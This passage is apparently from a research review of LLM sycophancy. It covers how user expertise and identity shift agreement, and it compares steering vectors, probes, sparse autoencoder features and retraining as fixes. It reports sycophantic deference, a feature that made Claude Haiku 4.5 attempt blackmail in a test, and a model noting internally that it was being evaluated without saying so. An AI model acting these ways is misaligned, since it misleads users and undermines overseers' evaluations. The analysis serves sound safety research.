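| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 / 47.5 / 45.8 | 23.9 / 37.6 / 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 / 58.7 / 61.9 | 39.5 / 42.7 / 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 / 74.3 / 77.8 | 51.4 / 56.0 / 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 / 61.3 / 64.3 | 43.1 / 39.5 / 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 / 56.8 / 58.5 | 45.8 / 44.8 / 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 / 89.2 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 71.5 / 70.6 |

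The paper's results, in the table above, show that agreement varied with expertise by 4.5 points for Qwen and 7.2 for Pythia, although its text gives 4.4 points as the maximum for any model. Its conclusion still mostly holds for first-person claims. In six of the seven models, advanced users got no more agreement than beginners, and usually slightly less.

When the claim came from a third person, however, agreement rose by 5.9 to 11.4 points in Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE as that person's expertise went from beginner to advanced. These four models must therefore distinguish levels of expertise in a way that affects their answers, at least when the expert is someone other than the user.

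First-person prompts produced more agreement in all 21 comparisons. The average gap in the table is about 16 points, although the text gives 13.6. The paper attributes the gap to grammatical person, but the third-person prompts also attribute the opinion to someone else. A model may be more likely to contradict an absent stranger than the person it is answering.

### When deference is reasonable

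If a model agreed with users only because it treated their claims as evidence, it would agree more with professors than with beginners. Similar rates of agreement with both suggest that something else causes it. Agreeing more with experts would not by itself be a fault.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, provide a way to judge how much a belief should move. They ask a model how likely a claim $X$ is, how likely some evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true or false, and how likely $X$ is given the evidence. They then compare the last answer with the one that Bayes' rule requires:

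$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

The same rule applies when the evidence is a user's assertion. Suppose a user says that two drugs are safe to take together, and the model initially thinks this 30% likely. A pharmacist might say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A novice, who is mostly guessing, might say so 60% and 40% of the time. These invented numbers give

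$$\text{pharmacist: } \frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.7}\approx 0.79 \qquad \text{novice: } \frac{0.6\times 0.3}{0.6\times 0.3+0.4\times 0.7}\approx 0.39$$

The same reply, treating the claim as 79% likely, would be a reasonable answer to the pharmacist but a sycophantic one to the novice.

If the model had started at 2% instead of 30%, the pharmacist's word should raise its estimate only to about 16%, so an expert should rarely overturn an answer to which the model assigns a high probability. The model also can't verify that the user is a pharmacist. If there is an even chance that the user is really a novice, the estimate should rise from 30% to about 56%, not 79%.

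Atwell and colleagues compared a prompt with no opinion, one in which a named third party held a view, and one in which the user held it. The tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. They measured the change in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and counted the difference between the user and third-party conditions as sycophancy. They did not compare experts with novices.

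For GPT-4o-mini, a production model at the time, the user's view moved the log-odds by 0.398, which would take a belief from 50% to about 60%. A third party's view moved them by 0.323, so only 0.075 was specific to the user. Comparing answers with and without an opinion would therefore have greatly overstated the model's sycophancy by this measure. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the total shift was 0.152, of which 0.069 was specific to the user. For Llama 3.2 1B, the total was 1.161, and essentially all of it was specific to the user.

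Subtracting the third party's effect is a sensible control, but the third parties were identified only by common first names, with no stated expertise. The Bayesian target also leaves out the opinion, so justified deference to a specialist would count as an error. An expertise test should give the user and the third party the same credentials, and ask the model how often such a person would make the claim if it were true and if it were false.

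Newer models seem to respond to a user's claimed expertise. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) had users object to a model's answers to economics questions neutrally, assertively or as an economics expert. Greater authority made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to give way in general. In GPT-5.4, it only strengthened the effect of the model's uncertainty on how often it gave way, which is closer to Bayesian updating. Olmo 3.1 32B showed both effects.

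### Whether models represent expertise

*When Truth Is Overridden* also claims that models do not encode a user's expertise. The researchers reduced activations from layer 32 of Llama 3.1 8B to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) and compared the average position for each type of prompt. The three expertise levels overlapped, with cosine similarities from 0.903 to 0.997, while prompts with only an opinion lay in nearly the opposite direction.

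This is weak evidence that the information is absent. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the presence of a self-description probably changes the activations more than the level it states. Layer 32 is also the model's last layer, where the vector mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give. The researchers did not train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The similarities even follow the expected order, with beginner and advanced the furthest apart.

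Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a usable direction in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations for statements of long experience and for statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Activation along this direction was higher when a user's profession matched the question. Adding the direction made answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them simpler, which supports the explanation based on tone.

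The same direction affected hiring decisions about fictional candidates. Gemma 2 2B hired 49.6% of them without steering, 74.6% with the direction added and 24.8% with it subtracted. But the researchers did not test whether the model agreed more with a user's false claim. The direction also responded to race and income when the prompt gave no profession, so "expertise" may be too narrow a name for it.

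### Changing authority and measuring agreement

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, came closer to a causal test of expertise. They added wrong hints to medical questions and attributed the hints to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Accuracy was about 60% without a hint. With the physician's hint, it fell to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. The student's hint had almost no effect. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), the loss of accuracy similarly grew from 0.019 to 0.356 as the endorser's expertise increased.

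For each question, Joswin and colleagues then subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the run without a hint switched between 63% and 82% of the answers to the hinted one. Adding the average difference across questions instead switched at most 7%. Adding the average difference between the physician and student hints also had almost no effect.

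They conclude that the authority signal is entangled with the content of each question. A simpler explanation is that their vectors contained the answer to each question. They intervened in Llama at layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. A vector taken there would include "the answer is B" for one question and "the answer is D" for another, and averaging the vectors would cancel these answers out. A direction for expertise might still work in earlier layers.

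Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, successfully used averaged directions in larger open models. One prompt attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source" and another to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. For each, they built a direction by subtracting activations on neutral prompts from activations on the authority prompt, then removed the directions one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points agreement with the wrong answer changed.

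| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the answer | User endorses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction consistently affected agreement with users more than agreement with sources. The effects of the two directions were less distinct in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

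Kumar and Chopra isolated the effect of the speaker better in a second experiment. They took the difference between source and user prompts, removed what the two had in common, and added the result to the tokens that named the speaker. Moving a source prompt towards "user" in this way, without changing its text, closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between source and user prompts. A representation of who is speaking can therefore change whether a model accepts a claim.

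Neither experiment isolates the user's expertise. In the first, the user always claimed to be a domain expert, so the user direction combines expertise, a stated opinion and the speaker being the user. In the second, the prompt described the source as a verified expert and the user simply as "the user", so the contrast mixes expertise with who is speaking. Repeating the second experiment with an expert user and a novice user would test the second route directly.

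### Politics, demographics and what the user wants

Probes for other user attributes often look very accurate. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations, and the best were 94% to 98% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did about as well without a language model. It predicted the same attributes from short sequences of words and letters, with accuracies of 98% for age, 92% for gender, 97% for education and 96% for socioeconomic status. The model may well represent its users, but the probes' accuracy could come entirely from wording. A feature that is active for "educated users" also needs to be compared with predictions from the text alone.

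*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced such an inference through individual neurons. A user shared a fact about themselves and asked for the information box from an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, so the model had to state a guess such as "Male". The experiment shows how a model can get from a preference to a demographic guess, but not whether it uses the guess when nobody asks for it.

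In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republican from Democratic text well. Tam then trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer. Of the ten features most useful for telling the parties apart, five corresponded to recognisable political themes, such as voting rights, and were active almost only on one party's tweets.

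Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the model's position. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Steering did not reverse its position on some prompts, and it opposed repealing Obamacare in both cases. Tam gives examples from 150 prompts but no success rate, and did not clamp the autoencoder features.

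Tam interprets the direction as part of the model's representation of its user, but the experiment does not establish this. The tweets had no user and the steering prompts did not mention one, so a direction for partisan writing would give the same results. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could steer the model and ask it separately what the user believes and what it would answer itself.

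For the tone route, the relevant attribute may be what the model assumes the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the user behind a message. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in descriptions of people asking for personal advice. They then trained probes on scores for assumptions such as validation-seeking. Steering along the probes' directions reduced social sycophancy (excessive affirmation of users and their actions), but the direction for objectivity-seeking had the opposite of the expected effect.

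### Links in a complete account

To explain identity-conditioned agreement with features, researchers would have to establish each link in a chain by intervention:

1. A feature represents the user's identity. It should be active for "I'm a conservative" but not for a conservative in a news story or a conservative character that the model is playing. Clamping it should change the model's description of the user.
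2. That feature affects another for the user's predicted opinion. Ablating the identity feature should weaken the prediction that this user opposes a higher minimum wage.
3. The predicted opinion affects the answer. Resetting it to its value without the self-description should restore the model's usual answer, even while the identity feature stays active.

If the answer still shifts after the last step, the user's identity must also affect it by another path. For expertise, the middle feature would represent how reliable the user's claim is, so clamping it should change the answer only when the user has made a claim.

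| Link | Closest causal evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is represented | Expertise direction in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B (Fuentes and Mueller) | Not a sparse autoencoder feature, and also responds to demographics |
| Identity changes a predicted opinion | None | The whole link |
| Predicted opinion changes the answer | Partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B (Tam) | May represent partisan writing, not a user's opinion |
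| The speaker's authority changes agreement | Source and user directions in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 (Kumar and Chopra) | Expertise not separated from being the user |

No one has shown any of these links by intervening on features or simpler directions in a production model. Anthropic's "loving" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes both tone and sycophancy, but it represents an emotion, not a type of user. For GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the evidence is behavioural. Matched prompts can help narrow down how a user's identity affects agreement in such models, but only someone with access to their activations can test which features are responsible.

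## Choosing between features and simpler methods to reduce sycophancy

A developer can reduce sycophancy without fully explaining it. The change has to make the model less sycophantic and leave it otherwise useful, and several methods can do this without features. Sparse autoencoders therefore need to offer an advantage over simpler methods, such as adding a sentence to the system prompt.

A developer with access to a model's activations can clamp a feature to a low value, remove a direction, or subtract a steering vector. A developer who can retrain the model can also use features to decide which weights to change. People who use a production model only through a company's interface can usually change just the prompt.

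### Clamping a feature or projecting it out

Clamping a feature to zero subtracts as much of its direction as the encoder detected. Projection ignores the encoder's activation and removes everything that lies along a chosen direction $u$ of length 1:

$$\text{clamping to zero: } x' = x - f(x)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{projection: } x' = x - (x\cdot u)\,u$$

In the three-feature dictionary from the first section, the praise feature points along (1, 0). Suppose training gave that feature an offset of −1, so it stays inactive until a text's component along that direction exceeds 1. A text with the vector (1.5, 0.87) activates it at 0.5. Clamping the feature to zero subtracts 0.5 and leaves 1.0 along the praise direction, while projection removes all 1.5.

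Projection also affects text unrelated to praise. A French text with the vector (−0.5, −0.87) doesn't activate the praise feature, so clamping doesn't change it, but projection moves it to (0, −0.87). Projection catches weak flattery that the encoder misses, but it also makes small changes to almost all other text.

Researchers reduced aggressiveness and sycophancy in Llama 3 8B Instruct with a form of projection. They selected the features whose encoder directions best matched an unwanted behaviour, optionally combined them into one axis, and projected that axis out of the model's activations. The gains were up to 3.6 times those of masked reconstruction, which alters the feature activations and passes the autoencoder's rebuilt vector to the later layers.

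The gain of 3.6 is the largest across the tests, but it may come from how aggressive the intervention is. Masked reconstruction is also a weak baseline if it discards the reconstruction error. Both methods start from the same kind of features, so the result is good evidence that how researchers apply features matters, but not that features work better than a difference-of-means direction, which researchers can project out in the same way.

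### Using features to decide what to retrain

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used features to guide retraining in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The method has four steps:

1. Run sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies through public dictionaries for several layers, and record each feature's highest activation on each reply.
2. Train a probe to distinguish the two kinds of reply from those activations.
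3. Use the dictionaries' decoders to translate the probe's weights into coordinates of the vector entering each MLP step, and select the coordinates with the largest weights, about 3% of the total.
4. Retrain only the MLP weights attached to those coordinates, using non-sycophantic replies to prompts that contain a false belief.

O'Brien and colleagues call the selected coordinates neurons. They also selected neurons with a probe trained directly on the model's activations, to test whether the dictionaries helped. They reran two existing methods as well, one that retrains the model on synthetic examples with randomly varied user opinions and one that retrains 48 attention heads.

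The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the user's view on the three sets of questions from Perez and colleagues. Lower is better, down to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

| Method | 2B: language research | 2B: politics | 2B: philosophy | 9B: language research | 9B: politics | 9B: philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
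| Synthetic examples | 49.3 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 98.6 | 74.6 | 98.7 |
| Attention heads | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| Neurons from direct probe | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |
| Neurons from SAE probe | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |

The SAE version scored lower than the direct-probe version in five of the six columns. However, both versions made the models considerably more sycophantic on politics. O'Brien and colleagues write that their method reduced sycophantic preferences on the political questions, which contradicts their results.

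The near-perfect 50% scores on the smaller model may also be misleading. If the sycophantic answers were evenly split between letters, a model could score about 50% by always choosing the same letter, without having learned to resist the user. A general preference for certain answers could also explain why political agreement rose while the other two kinds fell. Swapping the order of the options and reversing the user's views would test both possibilities.

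The SAE version did worse than the direct-probe version on other tests. On a benchmark where higher scores mean more acceptance of delusional statements, the SAE version raised the 9B model's score from 3.00 to 3.43, while the direct-probe version lowered it to 2.20. On a set of 53 open-ended questions, the SAE version raised the model's rate of sycophantic choices from 33% to 44%, while the direct-probe version lowered it to 30%. The percentages imply that only 27 of those questions tested for sycophancy, so the increase is about three answers.

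The two existing methods barely changed the 9B model, although O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which both substantially reduced sycophancy, so the reruns may have been poorly tuned for Gemma. O'Brien and colleagues also report no test of general ability, even though they warn that retraining so few neurons can easily go too far and make a model forget what it knew.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of accuracy figures for the probes. In one passage, the direct probe reaches 100% and the SAE probe between 93% and 100%. In another, the direct probe reaches about 60% and the SAE probe about 80%. It is therefore unclear which probe detected sycophancy better, and the better detector would not necessarily be better for choosing which neurons to retrain.

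### Cleaning a steering vector with features

A difference-of-means direction includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, even those unrelated to sycophancy. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to remove some of these differences. They kept the $k$ features whose average activations differed most between the sets, set the rest to zero, reconstructed the activations, and added back the reconstruction error. They then computed the difference-of-means direction from the resulting activations.

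We can write out exactly what this removes. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference in feature $j$'s average activation between the two sets, and $\Delta_\varepsilon$ the difference in the average reconstruction error. Then

$$v = \sum_{j}\Delta_j d_j + \Delta_\varepsilon, \qquad v_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{j\in I_k}\Delta_j d_j + \Delta_\varepsilon$$

where $I_k$ is the set of features kept. Cleaning removes many small differences and leaves every large one, whatever its cause.

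Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement feature differs by 3, a feature for multiple-choice letters differs by 2, and 400 irrelevant features differ by 0.1 each. If all the directions are perpendicular and there is no reconstruction error, the 400 small differences have a combined length of $0.1\times\sqrt{400} = 2$, the same as the letter feature's difference. Keeping only the top two features raises the vector's cosine similarity with agreement from 0.73 to 0.83. The letter feature is still in the vector, so removing the small differences can't correct for badly designed examples.

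Zhao and colleagues tested the method on layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 sycophancy examples and a dictionary of 131,072 features. They steered the model towards sycophancy on 50 open-ended questions, such as whether keeping secrets from a partner can be healthy. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply agreed, and the score is the number of additional agreeing replies divided by 50.

| Direction | Uncleaned | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 2,000 | *k* = 5,000 | *k* = 10,000 |
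|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 16% | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |

The cleaned difference-of-means direction did better than the uncleaned one at every setting, which is mildly encouraging. But its best result was only five replies, or 10 points, better than the uncleaned direction's best. If we treat the two results as independent, that gap has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so chance could account for it.

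Cleaning sometimes made other directions worse. It reduced the linear probe's score for AI coordination (a willingness to cooperate with other AI systems) from 24% to between 4% and 12%. It also reduced the difference-of-means score for refusal from 34% to between 26% and 32%.

Zhao and colleagues only added the cleaned vector, so their experiment also doesn't show whether subtracting it would reduce sycophancy. Their judge counted any agreement, even with a sensible opinion. A vector that combines at least 1,000 features is no easier to interpret than the original.

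Better examples may help more than cleaning afterwards. Bohacek and colleagues used replies at increasing levels of sycophancy, which makes it harder to select an irrelevant feature by chance. A feature that varies at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being higher on the sycophantic side when there are two levels, but only a 1 in 24 chance of increasing in the right order across four.

Graded replies can be made without a sparse autoencoder, so they could also be used to build a difference-of-means direction. Bohacek and colleagues report that their features matched or outperformed system prompts for steering, with less computation. A further test would be to compare those features with a direction built from the same replies.

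### What the simpler methods achieve

In Claude 3 Sonnet, sparse autoencoder features steered the model towards sycophancy better than directions built from one or two texts, but most developers can produce hundreds of examples. Vennemeyer and colleagues used thousands of examples to compute difference-of-means directions, which let them change praise and agreement almost independently. Researchers can therefore target one kind of sycophancy without a sparse autoencoder.

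Probes can also supply directions for steering. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compared probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention heads, for cases where a model abandons a correct answer. All three contained a detectable signal, but steering worked best in a few middle-layer heads. Probes trained on one set of factual questions also worked well on others. This fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that ablating a few attention heads removed most agreement with a user's stated answer, and suggests that the residual stream may be the wrong place to use a dictionary to intervene on factual agreement.

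Prompts are harder to judge from the published evidence. Anthropic found that neither prompting nor feature steering was clearly better at changing Claude 3 Sonnet's political answers. It is still sensible to try a prompt first, because it takes minutes to test, anyone can read it, and it gives a baseline that any method involving features should beat.

### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (2025) is the best-known general evidence against SAEs as steering tools. Even simple baselines outperformed SAEs on this benchmark, which covers steering towards many different concepts. Its template for example replies has a model answer an instruction while bringing in a given concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. Making a model mention a topic is quite different from stopping it from flattering people while keeping its replies sensible, so the methods might rank differently for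 sycophancy.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) is a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen found that when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Even the parts that relied only on interpretability chose features with surprisingly strong effects on the concepts in their labels. The poor results on AxBench may therefore come largely from choosing the wrong features, as Arad and colleagues' experiments with output features also suggest.

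However, this defence weakens one of the main attractions of an SAE, which is that training it requires no labelled examples of the behaviour. If good steering requires labelled examples to choose the features, a developer could use the same examples to build a difference-of-means direction, without training or running an SAE. The SAE would then be worth using only if it steered better, caused fewer side effects or explained more.

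Choosing a feature by reading its top examples can be little better than guessing. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when turned down. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored that feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

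With only the top examples, the average score was 0.457 (lower is better). Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved it slightly, to 0.446. Replacing those words with a list of the later features that each candidate connects to most strongly improved it to 0.381, and giving Claude all three kinds of information improved it to 0.355. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, and the groups were designed to be hard, but a praise feature that has split into several narrower ones would present the same difficulty.

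Goel and colleagues also compared several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Most connected to later features about discussing desperation, but one connected to features about acting on it. Only that one made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario when turned up. A search for a flattery feature could similarly return one feature for describing flatterers and another for flattering the user, and their examples could be almost indistinguishable.

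### Effects on the rest of the model's behaviour

Suppressing a feature can unintentionally damage other behaviour. In *Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope*, a forum study of Llama 3.1 8B, the top sycophancy feature looked like a promising target because its activation at the token where the model chooses its answer was 1.02 when the prompt contained social pressure and 0.096 when it did not. But the feature also responds to mathematical notation, so turning it down might make the model worse at mathematics.

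Amplifying features can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features reduced a model's general capabilities. The equivalent for sycophancy would be amplifying a feature for honesty or disagreement, which might make the model argue with users who are right.

Simpler directions also have side effects. Buchan's direction for reducing agreement also made Llama 3 8B less likely to affirm true statements, and subtracting the "loving" vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its replies harsher. No published comparison shows that features generally have smaller side effects than difference-of-means directions for the same reduction in sycophancy.

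Intervening only when a probe detects sycophancy can limit the damage. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are sycophantic, and the probe catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 45 sycophantic ones and about 48 acceptable ones. The intervention would affect 93 replies instead of all 1,000, although about half of the 93 would not need it.

A fair comparison would adjust the methods until they all reduced sycophancy by the same amount, then measure their other effects. Otherwise a weak intervention will look safe because it does very little. The tests should cover general ability, deserved praise, and how the model responds to true claims and to users in distress.

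### Finding causes that nobody thought to test

The stronger argument for SAEs is that they help with diagnosis. Researchers must decide in advance what to compare when they compute a difference-of-means direction, whereas a trained SAE already has millions of candidate features when they start investigating sycophancy, and they can reuse it for other behaviours. OpenAI's "provocative" feature is the best example, since few people would have thought to build a direction from angry political commentary to investigate why a model was agreeing too readily.

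Features can also show that a steering vector contains something unexpected. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that some sycophancy vectors in Phi-3 Mini contained features that seemed to track truth. The researchers gave the model MMLU questions paired with correct and incorrect answers. Single features from the sycophancy vectors were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options and 68.8% for the model's own accuracy.

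Steering with such a vector might therefore change both the model's tendency to please users and how it represents correct answers. A developer could not detect this from the vector's effect on a sycophancy benchmark, because either change could produce the same score.

SAEs may not be the only way to make such discoveries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. Cammarata found that with ordinary improvements in architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis holds for language models, neurons would offer the same chance of unexpected findings without SAEs' reconstruction error.

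### What laboratories use features for

Anthropic mainly uses features to investigate and monitor its models. Its researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important features active in it. They can then use those features as probes on other conversations or build attribution graphs from them. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the document released with the model), they used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

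Der, Kamath and Thompson describe two difficulties with this work in the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. An SAE produces a separate set of features for every token, and many of those features concern syntax or particular words. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations to examine.

Their solution, the turn-averaged SAE, learns to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in one user or assistant turn. The same reply then produces only 100 active features. They trained one on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and trained an ordinary SAE on the same data for comparison.

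In one example, the assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of features. Given the features of one turn, it picked the correct turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. Asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

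Turn-averaged features look well suited to sycophancy, which often depends on a whole reply. They keep the user's turn separate from the assistant's, and they were trained on conversations, unlike the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. But averaging would dilute a short compliment. A direction that reads 10 on 20 tokens and zero on the other 380 averages only 0.5. Locating the compliment within the reply would still require a method that works on individual tokens.

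Anthropic has also developed an alternative that produces sentences instead of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The descriptions can also mention a user's gender or occupation, which would help researchers study agreement that depends on the user's identity.

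Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a practical reason for using sentences instead of SAE features: trained researchers still have to interpret SAE output carefully. Sentences are easier to read, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Researchers would need to test a description such as "the model wants to please this user" by intervention, just as they would a feature's label.

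Anthropic's wider priorities have changed in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

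In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Goodfire released a tool for steering Llama 3 8B in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* and had deprecated the tool's interface by February 2026.

These changes make features less central, but diagnosis is still a reasonable use for them. A developer who finds that a new model flatters people more than the last one could use features to learn what changed, then correct the training data and test the new model's behaviour. The final model would not need an SAE running alongside it.

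### Matching the method to the problem

The choice depends mostly on the developer's access to the model and whether they already know what they want to change. When two methods reduce sycophancy equally well, the simpler one is better because it has fewer parts that can fail.

| Situation | Try first | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through a company's interface | A prompt | Whether the model still agrees with users who are right |
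| Access to activations, with many labelled examples | A difference-of-means direction or a probe | Praise and agreement separately, and general ability |
| A steering vector with unexplained side effects | An SAE, to see what the vector contains | Whether removing the suspect features improves new replies |
| Permission to retrain the model | Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples | Political and open-ended questions as well as factual ones |
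| Sycophancy with an unknown cause | Attribution over SAE features, followed by ablation | Control features and other prompts |
| Many long conversations to review | A probe for known problems, turn-averaged features for unknown ones | Short compliments that averaging might hide |
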